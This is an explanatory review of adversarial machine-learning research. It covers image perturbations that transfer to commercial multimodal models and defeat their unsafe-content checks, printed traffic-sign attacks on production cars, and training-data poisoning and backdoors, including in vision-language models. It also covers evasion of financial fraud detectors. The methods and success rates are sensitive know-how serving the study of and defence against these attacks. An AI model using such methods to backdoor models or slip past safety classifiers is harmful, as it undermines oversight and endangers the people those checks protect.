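A multimodal model accepts pictures as well as text and replies in words. Many of them begin with a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The encoders inside commercial products are secret, but anyone can download CLIP, a family of encoders trained on pictures and their captions. An attacker picks a source picture x and a target picture x_tar and looks for a small change that makes several open encoders f₁, f₂, … represent the two alike:

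minimise over δ: Σₘ D( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_tar) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

D measures the difference between two representations. The attacker then sends x + δ to the commercial model, which they have not queried before. In the usual test, the commercial model describes both pictures and another language model scores how similar the descriptions are. The attack succeeds if the score passes a threshold.

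The choice of surrogate matters a great deal. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), the strongest earlier attack, built on three ordinary image classifiers, lowered the average accuracy of five commercial models only from 79.2% to 56.8%. That attack could succeed by causing any mistake, which is easier than getting the model to describe a chosen picture.

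Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three CLIP encoders. They noticed that the changes made by failed attacks resembled uniform noise, so at every step they cropped the picture at random and matched only that crop to the target. This put recognisable details of the target into the changes. With ε at 16/255, the attack succeeded on 95% of pictures with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

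Those figures used a similarity threshold of 0.3, but researchers in 2026 mostly used 0.5. At 0.5, the same attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded on 29.1% of pictures in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and on 21.9% in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Both groups then built stronger attacks. Nie and colleagues matched the pictures across several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last. Jia and colleagues added a separate match between small regions of the two pictures and varied the brightness and color balance during the search. The table gives their success rates with ε at 16/255 and 1,000 pairs of pictures.

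| Model | Nie and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not in this test | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra, Sol) | not in this test | 55.7%, 59.6%, 61.4% |
| Claude 4.6 | 81.6% | 74.4% (Sonnet) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not in this test | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not in this test | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 80.9% | 78.9% (Flash-Lite) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not in this test | 81.2% |
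| Grok 4.3 | 85.7% | not in this test |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83.2% | not in this test |

Newer models are sometimes harder to fool. One attack in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33% and 47% of the time on two small GPT-5 models. Jia and colleagues likewise had less success against GPT-5.6 than against GPT-5.5. But attack methods have improved faster than the models, and no model in either group's main tests was close to immune. The lowest success rate among Nie and colleagues' 24 models was 49.2%, on Seed 2.0.

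A budget of 16/255 is four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet. When Nie and colleagues reduced it to 8/255, average success on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. JPEG compression lowered the success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack only from 85.5% to 80.3%, measured on 100 pairs across six models. The best of the six defences they tried, a learned purification method, reduced it to 58.7%.

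Nie and colleagues also tested the attack on a decision that matters to a business, whether a picture contains unsafe content. The attack cut the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 caught from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 caught from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. The attack's success rate at making GPT-5.5 describe the target scene rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high reasoning effort, presumably because the model was reasoning about a picture it had already misread.

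Most of these results came from automated tests, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered pictures misleading GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser pages. The examples are few and selected, so they don't give a success rate.

### Printing the attack

A physical attacker cannot set the pixels that reach the model. The attacker prints a pattern, and a camera then records it from some distance and angle in whatever light there is. The usual solution is to look for one pattern that works on average over many random distortions T, such as changes of size, angle and brightness:

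maximise over δ: the average over T of L( F_θ(T(x + δ)), z )

The pattern usually covers a limited area, such as a sticker, but within that area it can be as bold as the printer allows.

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University printed patterned glasses frames that made a face-recognition network mistake the wearer for someone else. They photographed the wearers indoors, in controlled lighting. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues at Google printed a sticker that made an image classifier label a nearby banana as a toaster. Traffic signs became the most popular target, because a sticker on a stop sign is cheap and the possible harm is obvious.

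Printed versions of three traffic sign attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, had shown some ability to transfer between research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt all three because nobody had released the code, and tested them outdoors at up to 30 metres. Against the detector it was designed to fool, RP2 hid the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, so its 56.8% average over all distances greatly overstates how well it works at close range.

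### Printed signs and production cars

Researchers have occasionally tried such signs on a real car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. Later tests also used one car each, so they provide little evidence about other cars.

Wang and colleagues tested four 2023 and 2024 cars from best-selling US brands. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph signs. They tried to hide the signs with the three attacks, each built on two surrogate detectors, for a total of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Each car recognised every unaltered sign of the types it supported.

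In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed all three times. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between research models. One of the two successful attacks used RP2, which had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%, while FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8%, did not fool any of the cars. The laboratory transfer rates were therefore a poor guide both to how often attacks would work on the cars and to which ones would.

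The researchers traced part of the gap to a design choice. In three of the four cars, once the system had recognised a sign, it remembered the sign until the car had passed it, even when they removed the sign after one second and waited a full minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign then has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. If the approach has m such moments and the attack succeeds with probability x at each, the sign stays hidden with probability

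xᵐ

An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, and the probability is

1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x at 50% and m at 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to SIB's measured results on six research detectors it was not designed for. They estimated a success rate of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for creating a fake one. They did not test fake signs on the cars, but the memory that protects a real sign should also make a fake one more dangerous.

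Memory cannot explain all of the failed attacks, because the only car without it resisted every attack, and the car that RP2 and SIB fooled had it. Something else about the commercial systems must also have mattered, perhaps their training data or the way they process the camera image.

The slow driving may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. If the system needs one second to recognise a sign from 30 metres away, a car at 5 mph gives it about 13 chances, and a car at 25 mph gives it fewer than three. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on 24% of slow approaches and 75% of faster ones. The attackers also made each sign once, from a surrogate, and did not adjust it after seeing how the cars reacted. Someone who bought one of the cars could keep testing new signs without the manufacturer knowing.

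## How training images are poisoned

Unlike evasion, poisoning damages the model itself, and the damage lasts until someone retrains the model on clean examples. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning, most of them about images, and sorts the attacks by the attacker's goal.

### Three aims

The oldest aim of poisoning is to lower a classifier's overall accuracy, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning. The simplest method is to flip labels. If an attacker relabels some stop signs as speed limits, the classifier shifts its boundary between the two classes and makes more mistakes on everyone's images.

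A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen image, which the attacker does not alter. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. The attacker poisons a small part of the training set so that one particular bag passes as safe, and the system works normally for all other luggage.

With a backdoor, as in the stop-sign example, the attacker doesn't have to choose the image in advance, because any input that carries the trigger can activate the backdoor.

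Indiscriminate poisoning works best on simple models. Against deep networks, attacks that leave every label correct require altering a large share of the training set, and Cinà and colleagues consider it an open question whether a practical version exists. Anyone who tests the model before using it will also notice a drop in overall accuracy. Most research on images therefore concerns targeted attacks and backdoors.

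How hard these attacks are depends partly on who sets the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes pictures slightly and leaves their labels correct, so the pictures can pass a human check. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) that such an attacker needs no access to the labelling process and could leave the pictures on the web for a program to collect.

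It also depends on how the victim trains. Some victims train a network from scratch, while others download one already trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on a small dataset of their own, often retraining only the last layer. Others, like the customer in the stop-sign example, have a contractor do all the training.

### Why the best poison is expensive to find

Suppose the attacker may alter P of the training images, each by at most ε per pixel, and wants the model to give the image x_t the wrong label t. The problem has two levels:

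minimise over δ₁ … δ_P: L(F_θ\*(x_t), t), where θ\* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ L(F_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), zᵢ)

The attacker picks the changes δ, the victim trains on the resulting images and gets the parameters θ\*, and the attacker's score depends on θ\*. The change δᵢ is zero for images the attacker does not control. In the indiscriminate version, the attacker instead maximises the loss on ordinary images. In the backdoor version, x_t stands for images that carry the trigger.

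An evasion attacker holds θ fixed and needs one forward and one backward pass for each improvement. A poisoner has to train a model on a set of changes to find out how good they are. Improving the changes by following a gradient is harder still, because the attacker has to work out how a small change to one pixel would affect every later parameter update. Researchers have done this for simple models such as logistic regression, but it is not feasible for a deep network. The problem is hard in theory even when the attacker can only change labels and the victim trains a linear classifier. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that measuring how well a dataset withstands such an attack is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

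*MetaPoison* (2020) introduced a shortcut for designing poisoned images that simulates only a couple of training steps ahead and averages over many networks at different stages of training. It was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch, but it still takes a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues calculated that attacking CIFAR-10 this way with 24 networks takes as much computation as about 8,900 passes through the training set. For ImageNet, they estimated more than 500 days on one of their graphics processors.

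Most other attacks avoid the inner problem. They rely on a rule of thumb about what a network will learn from a given picture.

### A patch as the trigger

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits before stop signs. In both cases, they put relabelled copies of images, with a trigger added, into the training set. One trigger for the digits was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST images.

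BadNets tests all 90 ways of making a network read one digit as another. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of digits with the trigger. The attack still worked when the altered copies made up only 10% of the training data, which for MNIST is about 6,000 images. That is a large share, but a contractor who runs the whole training can alter that many images.

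The network had learned to detect the trigger. Some filters in its first layer responded almost only to the bright pixel. In the stop-sign detector, groups of neurons near the output activated only when the sticker was present.

A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the sticker, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. When they multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before passing the network on, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and 68.3% on ordinary signs.

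A person who looks through the training images can spot a yellow square that appears repeatedly on mislabeled images. Later attacks use triggers that are harder to see, such as a faint pattern blended into the whole image or a slight warping of it. Others use objects that belong in the scene, such as sunglasses on a face.

### Making two pictures collide

Shafahi and colleagues wanted a poison that anyone would label correctly. Their attack uses the feature representation f(x), which is the list of numbers that a network's last hidden layer produces for a picture x. Pictures that the network treats as similar have similar lists. The attacker picks a target x_t, say a fish, and a base picture b from the class it should end up in, say a dog, and looks for a picture x that solves:

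minimise over x: ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term makes x resemble the fish in the network's features, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. The attack starts from the dog image and alternates between a step that brings the features closer to the fish's and a step that moves the pixels back towards the dog's.

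The finished picture looks like a dog, so an honest person labels it "dog". When the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes has to move to put this picture on the dog side. The fish is right next to it in feature space, so it ends up on the dog side too.

In Shafahi and colleagues' main test, the victim retrained only the last layer of a well-known image network, on 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned picture. They ran the test 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the attack always worked. Accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that these conditions favored the attack. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could memorize every one, including the poison.

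One poisoned picture was not enough when the victim retrained all the layers. Retraining changed the early layers until the network again represented the poisoned dog as a dog, while its representation of the target fish stayed the same. The attack overcame this by blending a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each poisoned picture and by using many different base pictures. With 50 poisoned pictures among CIFAR-10's 50,000 (0.1%), it made a small network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

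This attacker needs to know the network's parameters but not the training data. Knowing the parameters is plausible in fine-tuning, because many people start from the same few public networks.

### Matching the gradient

An attacker who could insert the target image with the wrong label would not need any of this, because the network would simply learn the wrong answer. Geiping and colleagues found a way to get nearly the same effect from correctly labelled pictures. Training on the mislabelled target would push the parameters in a particular direction, given by this gradient:

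g_t = ∇_θ L(F_θ(x_t), t)

The poisoned pictures push the parameters too, and their combined gradient is:

g_p = Σᵢ ∇_θ L(F_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), zᵢ), summed over the P poisoned pictures

The attack makes the two point the same way by minimising one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The attacker takes one network trained on clean data and holds its parameters fixed. They choose P training pictures from class t, add random changes within the budget, and adjust those changes in 250 small steps to lower B. At each step they shift, crop or flip the pictures at random, as the victim probably will during training. They repeat this from eight random starting points and keep the set with the lowest B. When the victim trains a new network, each step that reduces the loss on the poisoned pictures should also push the network towards giving the target the wrong label.

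The attacker matches the gradients for one set of parameters, but the victim's network goes through many others during training. Geiping and colleagues found that a poisoned network's training gradient pointed partly in the attacker's direction throughout, while on clean data it pointed away.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the pictures poisoned and changes of up to 16 brightness levels, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained from scratch. The feature-collision method succeeded 1.25% of the time in the same set-up. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the pictures poisoned and changes of up to eight levels, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, and preparing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

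When the victim used the random shifts and flips and the attacker did not allow for them, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. Allowing for them brought it back to 91.25%. The attackers also uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's data, without knowing the model's design. The wrong label came first in one of five runs and was among the top five labels in all five, but this test allowed changes of up to 32 levels.

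| Attack | What the victim trains | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Success | Who sets the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger, digits | Nothing (the attacker trains) | About 6,000 or more | 10% or more | Over 99% | Attacker |
| Feature collision, dogs and fish | Last layer only | 1 | 0.06% | 100% | Victim |
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10 | All layers of a pre-trained network | 50 | 0.1% | About 60% | Victim |
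| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | A new network | 500 | 1% | 90% | Victim |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet | A new network | About 640 | 0.05% | 80% | Victim |

### The same attacks under equal conditions

The figures in that table come from different networks, datasets and poisoning budgets, so they don't show which attack is best or how serious the threat is. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues first rebuilt four published attacks in roughly their original settings, then ran them and two newer attacks in a common test.

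In the common test, no pixel could change by more than 8/255. The researchers drew the target and the base pictures at random, trained the networks with the usual methods, including random crops and flips, and averaged the results over 100 trials. To test fine-tuning, they took networks trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset, and retrained the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. To test training from scratch, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 pictures. They tested the poison on the one network the attacker knew and on two designs the attacker had not seen.

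Besides feature collision, the test included these attacks:

- Convex polytope surrounds the target with several poisoned pictures in feature space. Bullseye polytope is a refinement of it.
- The clean-label backdoor first distorts each picture so that the network finds its real content hard to use, then adds a patch.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor makes clean-looking pictures collide with pictures that carry the patch, so the patch itself never appears in the training data.

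| Attack | Original setting, rebuilt | Fine-tuning, known network | Fine-tuning, unseen networks | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | Not rebuilt | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not rebuilt | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

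The last column is a slightly unfair test of the collision attacks, which were designed for fine-tuning. The clean-label backdoor was designed for training from scratch, yet its success rate still fell from 86% to 1%, with 500 poisoned images in both tests.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed one thing at a time in the original settings. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when they replaced the small, older network with a ResNet-18, and to 7% when they flipped the target picture left to right. The effect of the flip matters for any attack on a physical object, because a camera will never take exactly the picture the attacker planned for. Cutting the perturbation budget to 8/255 reduced the clean-label backdoor's success rate from 86% to 10%. Some of the original "clean" poisons needed budgets so large that the images no longer looked clean, and one poisoned cat was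 unrecognisable.

These results are why the researchers doubt that the attacks generalise. The inventors had often tested them on one pair of classes, in 50 trials or fewer, and on networks that few people would use. Three of the four attacks had also been tested with the same pictures for pre-training and fine-tuning, which a real victim would rarely do. Using separate pictures did not always weaken an attack, though. Convex polytope's success rate rose from 88% to 100% when that was the only change to its original setup.

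The share of poisoned data is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. With the share fixed at 1%, the convex polytope attack succeeded every time with five poisoned pictures among 500, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92% over the same increase in size. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, so a bank may be wrong to count on its volume of transactions to dilute them.

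Some attacks still worked in the test. Gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time against networks trained from scratch, and Geiping and colleagues got about 41% on the same test by preparing the poison on six networks of three designs. On a harder set of small photographs in 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded every time when a known network was fine-tuned on the poisoned images, and 44% of the time when the network was trained from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many published methods pose no practical threat, but that some recent ones are cause for concern.

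They also asked how many pictures an attacker could get into a dataset. They looked at the first 100 Google Images results for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The website that supplied the most pictures for a class supplied between 5 and 14. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, an attacker who controlled 10% of the pictures in one class would control 0.01% of the whole, far less than most attacks assumed.

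### Buying a share of the web's pictures

Very large image datasets such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries, are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the websites have since closed, and anyone can buy their expired domain names and serve whatever pictures they like from the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that a poisoner can gain control of 0.01% of such a dataset this way for about $60.

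Carlini and colleagues found that expired domains hosted 0.71% of the pictures in LAION-400M and 6.48% of those in the oldest dataset they studied, from 2010. Sorting the domains by price per picture, they calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each of ten datasets. For LAION-400M that is about 40,000 pictures. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, because some of the domains had expired during the nearly year-long collection.

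The researchers bought six domains for each dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded it. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they sent back only an error message.

Attackers cannot write false captions because the captions are fixed in the list, but they can buy domains whose captions already contain the word they want. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a CLIP model on the result. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. In another test, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat a chosen harmless image as explicit, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

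In these attacks, 1,000 poisoned pictures in 400 million had more effect than 500 in 50,000 did in the common test, probably because nobody looks at the pictures in a web-scale dataset. The attacker can therefore pair any picture with a caption that names something else, which amounts to setting a wrong label, and doesn't need to keep the changes small. These attacks are closer to *BadNets* than to clean-label poisoning, except that the attacker has no influence over the training.

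The researchers looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. In one dataset, a single domain had changed hands and was serving different pictures, but these were advertisements. Cruder poisoning does happen. Cinà and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who uploaded mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. Three years after the expired-domain study, *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned datasets, still cites it as evidence that poisoning is practical at scale.

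### Keeping poison out

A dataset's publisher can guard against swapped pictures by listing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, so that anyone who downloads a picture can check that it hasn't changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. But websites often resize and re-encode pictures, which changes their hashes. By April 2022, about 175 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed noticeably, and a strict check would have rejected all of them. Three large datasets released after the study still had no hashes.

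A hash can show that a picture is the one the publisher saw, but not whether it was already poisoned. Cinà and colleagues list more than 70 defences against poisoning. Some remove suspicious training examples, some change the training so that no single example has much influence, and others inspect the finished model for a trigger. About 50 had been tested against patch triggers, but only one against two-level targeted attacks in which the poisoner also changes labels, and none against clean-label attacks that lower overall accuracy.

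Geiping and colleagues found that filters which look for unusual examples did little better than guessing against their attack, because the poisoned images had the same distribution as the clean ones. Adding noise during training, a method called differential privacy, weakened the attack, but reducing its success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

### Image-text models in 2025 and 2026

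Researchers have since adapted most of these ideas to models that handle both images and text. CLIP learns by matching pictures to captions, so an attacker can poison it with picture-caption pairs. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a patch to random pictures and pairs each one with a caption naming the target class. The attacker can take the caption's wording from the 80 stock phrases that CLIP's developers published for testing the model. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacks CLIP through the text instead of the pictures.

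Models that describe images in words give an attacker more possible targets, because they can output any text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TrojVLM, an attack that makes the model insert a fixed phrase into its description when the trigger is present. The rest of the description stays accurate, so a reader has less reason to suspect an attack. A companion attack, VLOOD, works with unrelated data when the attacker cannot get the original training set. In both, the attacker must run the training and add loss terms that preserve the model's ordinary answers.

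*CBV* (2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the model and can only publish a poisoned dataset and hope that somebody uses it. The attack uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators, to make poisoned pictures that look like the clean ones. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) targets ordinary image classifiers and also starts from a poisoned public dataset. It computes a different trigger for each picture, so there is no repeated patch for a defender to find, but the attacker has to change the labels as well as the pictures.

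## Which changes to a financial record are possible

A picture stays valid as long as its pixel values stay in range, but a financial record must satisfy many more rules, which an institution can check automatically. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes systems in which a monitor quarantines any record that breaks a rule and returns a rejection, whatever score the model would have given it.

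### Pixels and fields

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, sorted the rules into four kinds:

- **Type.** A number of open accounts is a whole number, and a loan's purpose comes from a fixed list. Models usually receive a category as a one-hot block, a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the category that applies. An attack designed for pixels can turn this into a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard.
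- **Range.** A payment amount must be positive, and an age must be plausible.
- **Mutability.** Some fields are outside the attacker's control, such as a credit bureau's record of past repayments.
- **Relations between fields.** A person cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total.

Lending Club's loan data restricts which changes are possible. After preparation, the 2021 version has 47 inputs with 94 limits on their range. Nineteen inputs are fixed because the lender controls them, and ten relations link one field to others. The 2026 paper *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* tested HopSkipJump, an image attack that follows the model's decision boundary. The attack did not account for such rules and produced invalid values for the field that records a US state. A version that followed the rules took little extra time.

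The clearest relation is the one for a loan's monthly instalment:

I = L · r(1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)

L is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate and T is the number of months. For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, (1 + r)ᵀ is 1.43077, so the instalment is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077 / 0.43077 = 332.14.

Suppose the model gives loans with high instalments a higher risk score. A gradient attack will lower the instalment, say to 300, and leave the amount, term and interest rate unchanged, so the record describes a loan that cannot exist. To get an instalment of 300 on the same terms, an applicant has to borrow 9,032 instead of 10,000. Spreading the 10,000 over 60 months would cut the instalment to 222.44, but the total repaid would rise from about 11,957 to 13,347.

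The rule that the instalment must match the other fields excludes only records that nobody could submit. The applicant does not fill in the instalment; the lender calculates it from the other fields, so it will match whatever amount and term the applicant requests.

A record also has far fewer inputs than a picture. In the earlier linear example, changing 30 fields would move the score by only about 0.009, compared with 47 for a color picture, if both models had the same average weight. But if the record model's average weight were 1 and the attacker could change each field by 0.1, the score would move by 3, enough to take a probability from 18% to 82%, and changing one influential field may be enough on its own.

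### When a small change is not an unnoticed one

In an image attack, the budget keeps the change small enough that people don't notice it and the correct label stays the same, since a very slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. A small change to a financial record can be noticeable, and it can change the correct label. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, the systematic review, gives the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field has changed, but the applicant is now a worse risk and refusing the loan would be right.

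A payment with a stolen card is fraud whether it is for 480 euros or 20, so changing the amount cannot make the label wrong. The thief also has no original payment to stay close to. Lunghi and colleagues, who developed the FRAUD-RLA attack, note that fraudsters can choose the values of the fields they control from scratch. They divide a transaction into fields the attacker controls, such as the amount, fields the attacker knows but cannot change, and fields the attacker does not know, such as the card's history. Unlike the thief, a loan applicant can make changes that affect the correct label, because actually earning more would reduce the real risk, while overstating income would not.

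Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, kept the idea of an imperceptible attack but changed its meaning. For them, an attack is imperceptible if it passes the fraud check without anyone noticing. What matters is therefore which fields staff look at, and they built a distance around that:

distance = ‖ p · (αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]) ‖

Here p is the list of changes, and h is 1 for a field that staff check and 0 for one they don't. The field's importance to the model is v, from 0 to 1, and α and β are weights. With both weights at 0.5, the size of a change to a checked field of importance 0.9 is multiplied by 0.95, and a change to an unchecked field of the same importance by 0.05. For an unchecked field of importance 0.1 the multiplier is 0.45, since changing it would achieve little. The search therefore favours fields that influence the model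 but that staff don't check.

An earlier attack, LowProFool, also weights the fields, using each one's correlation with the label, as He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) explain in *TabAttackBench*. It favors changes to weakly correlated fields, on the assumption that people notice them less. Cartella and colleagues separate what people check from what the model uses, so an attacker can target fields that affect the model's decision but that people are less likely to check.

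In one study, researchers adapted three attacks from image research, Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO, to loan applications. They used 1,000 German applications with 20 fields each and treated the rejected ones as frauds. The target was XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The researchers assumed that staff would check ten of the fields and that an applicant could not alter four others, including age and credit history. They ran the attacks on 82 applications that the model had correctly rejected.

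Without adaptation, HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack and ZOO failed every time. They stopped too early because the software assumed that a score under 0.5 meant acceptance, but this model rejected anything above 0.192. With the threshold corrected, all three succeeded every time, but 87.0% of the values altered by HopSkipJump were impossible, as were 47.6% for Boundary Attack and 1.6% for ZOO. The researchers removed the impossible changes by rounding whole-number fields, restoring one-hot blocks and freezing the four fixed fields, and the attacks still succeeded every time.

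With the new distance, Boundary Attack altered 214 checked fields across the 82 applications, down from 592. The reduction was smaller for HopSkipJump (554 to 465) and ZOO (159 to 133). In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and got the loan accepted. However, the lender may be able to verify that field, and the experiment did not model verification.

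Cartella and colleagues also attacked an unnamed commercial fraud detector. They trained a surrogate model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted them to the real system. The risk score fell for 35 of them, and the system accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without a human check. A sample this small gives only a rough success rate, and the researchers assumed that the attacker had the training data. Even so, evidence from a working system is rare, and the success rate was far below the 100% they got by attacking a model directly.

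Lunghi and colleagues argue that a card fraudster shouldn't try to make an attack imperceptible. Investigators see only the few transactions that the detector marks as suspicious, so a person will probably never see an attack that gets past the automatic checks. Staying close to an original payment then only limits the attacker's choices. Lunghi and colleagues give this as one reason image attacks are inefficient against fraud detectors. It also means that a test allowing only small changes to a payment may understate what a thief could do.

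The argument that changes to a record need not be inconspicuous is strong for card payments and weaker where people read most of the files. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) cites research with a major bank in which staff could still catch an altered loan application by hand, so keeping changes inconspicuous remained important. An insurance claim with invoices and a written account of the loss is more like a loan application than a card payment.

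Nobody has a good measure of what a person reading an altered record would notice. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes seven properties of an imperceptible attack. He et al. score attacks on four quantities, including how close the altered record is to the original and how few fields changed. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used L2 distance in *TabularBench* because it was the most established choice, but acknowledge that researchers had not compared the proposed measures with one another or with human judgement.

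### Attacks that keep the record valid

In their 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues trained a neural network on Lending Club data and attacked 4,000 loans in the class that the attacker wants to escape. PGD, the standard multi-step attack on images, ignores the rules that make a loan record valid. It changed the model's answer for 22.2% of the loans, but none of the altered records was valid. The researchers then passed PGD's results to a mathematical solver, which looked for a valid record near each one. The solver found one for 2.4% of the loans, and the model classified all of those records correctly.

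A search for valid records therefore has to take the rules into account from the start. The researchers turned each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves further from obeying it:

- For "a is at most b", the penalty is max(0, a − b).
- For "a equals b", it is |a − b|.
- For a field with a list of allowed values, it is the distance to the nearest one.

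If the 10,000 loan shows an instalment of 300, the penalty for the loan formula is 32.14 before any rescaling. Their first attack, C-PGD, follows the gradient of the loss minus the sum of the penalties:

maximise over δ: L(F_θ(x + δ), z) − Σᵢ penaltyᵢ(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

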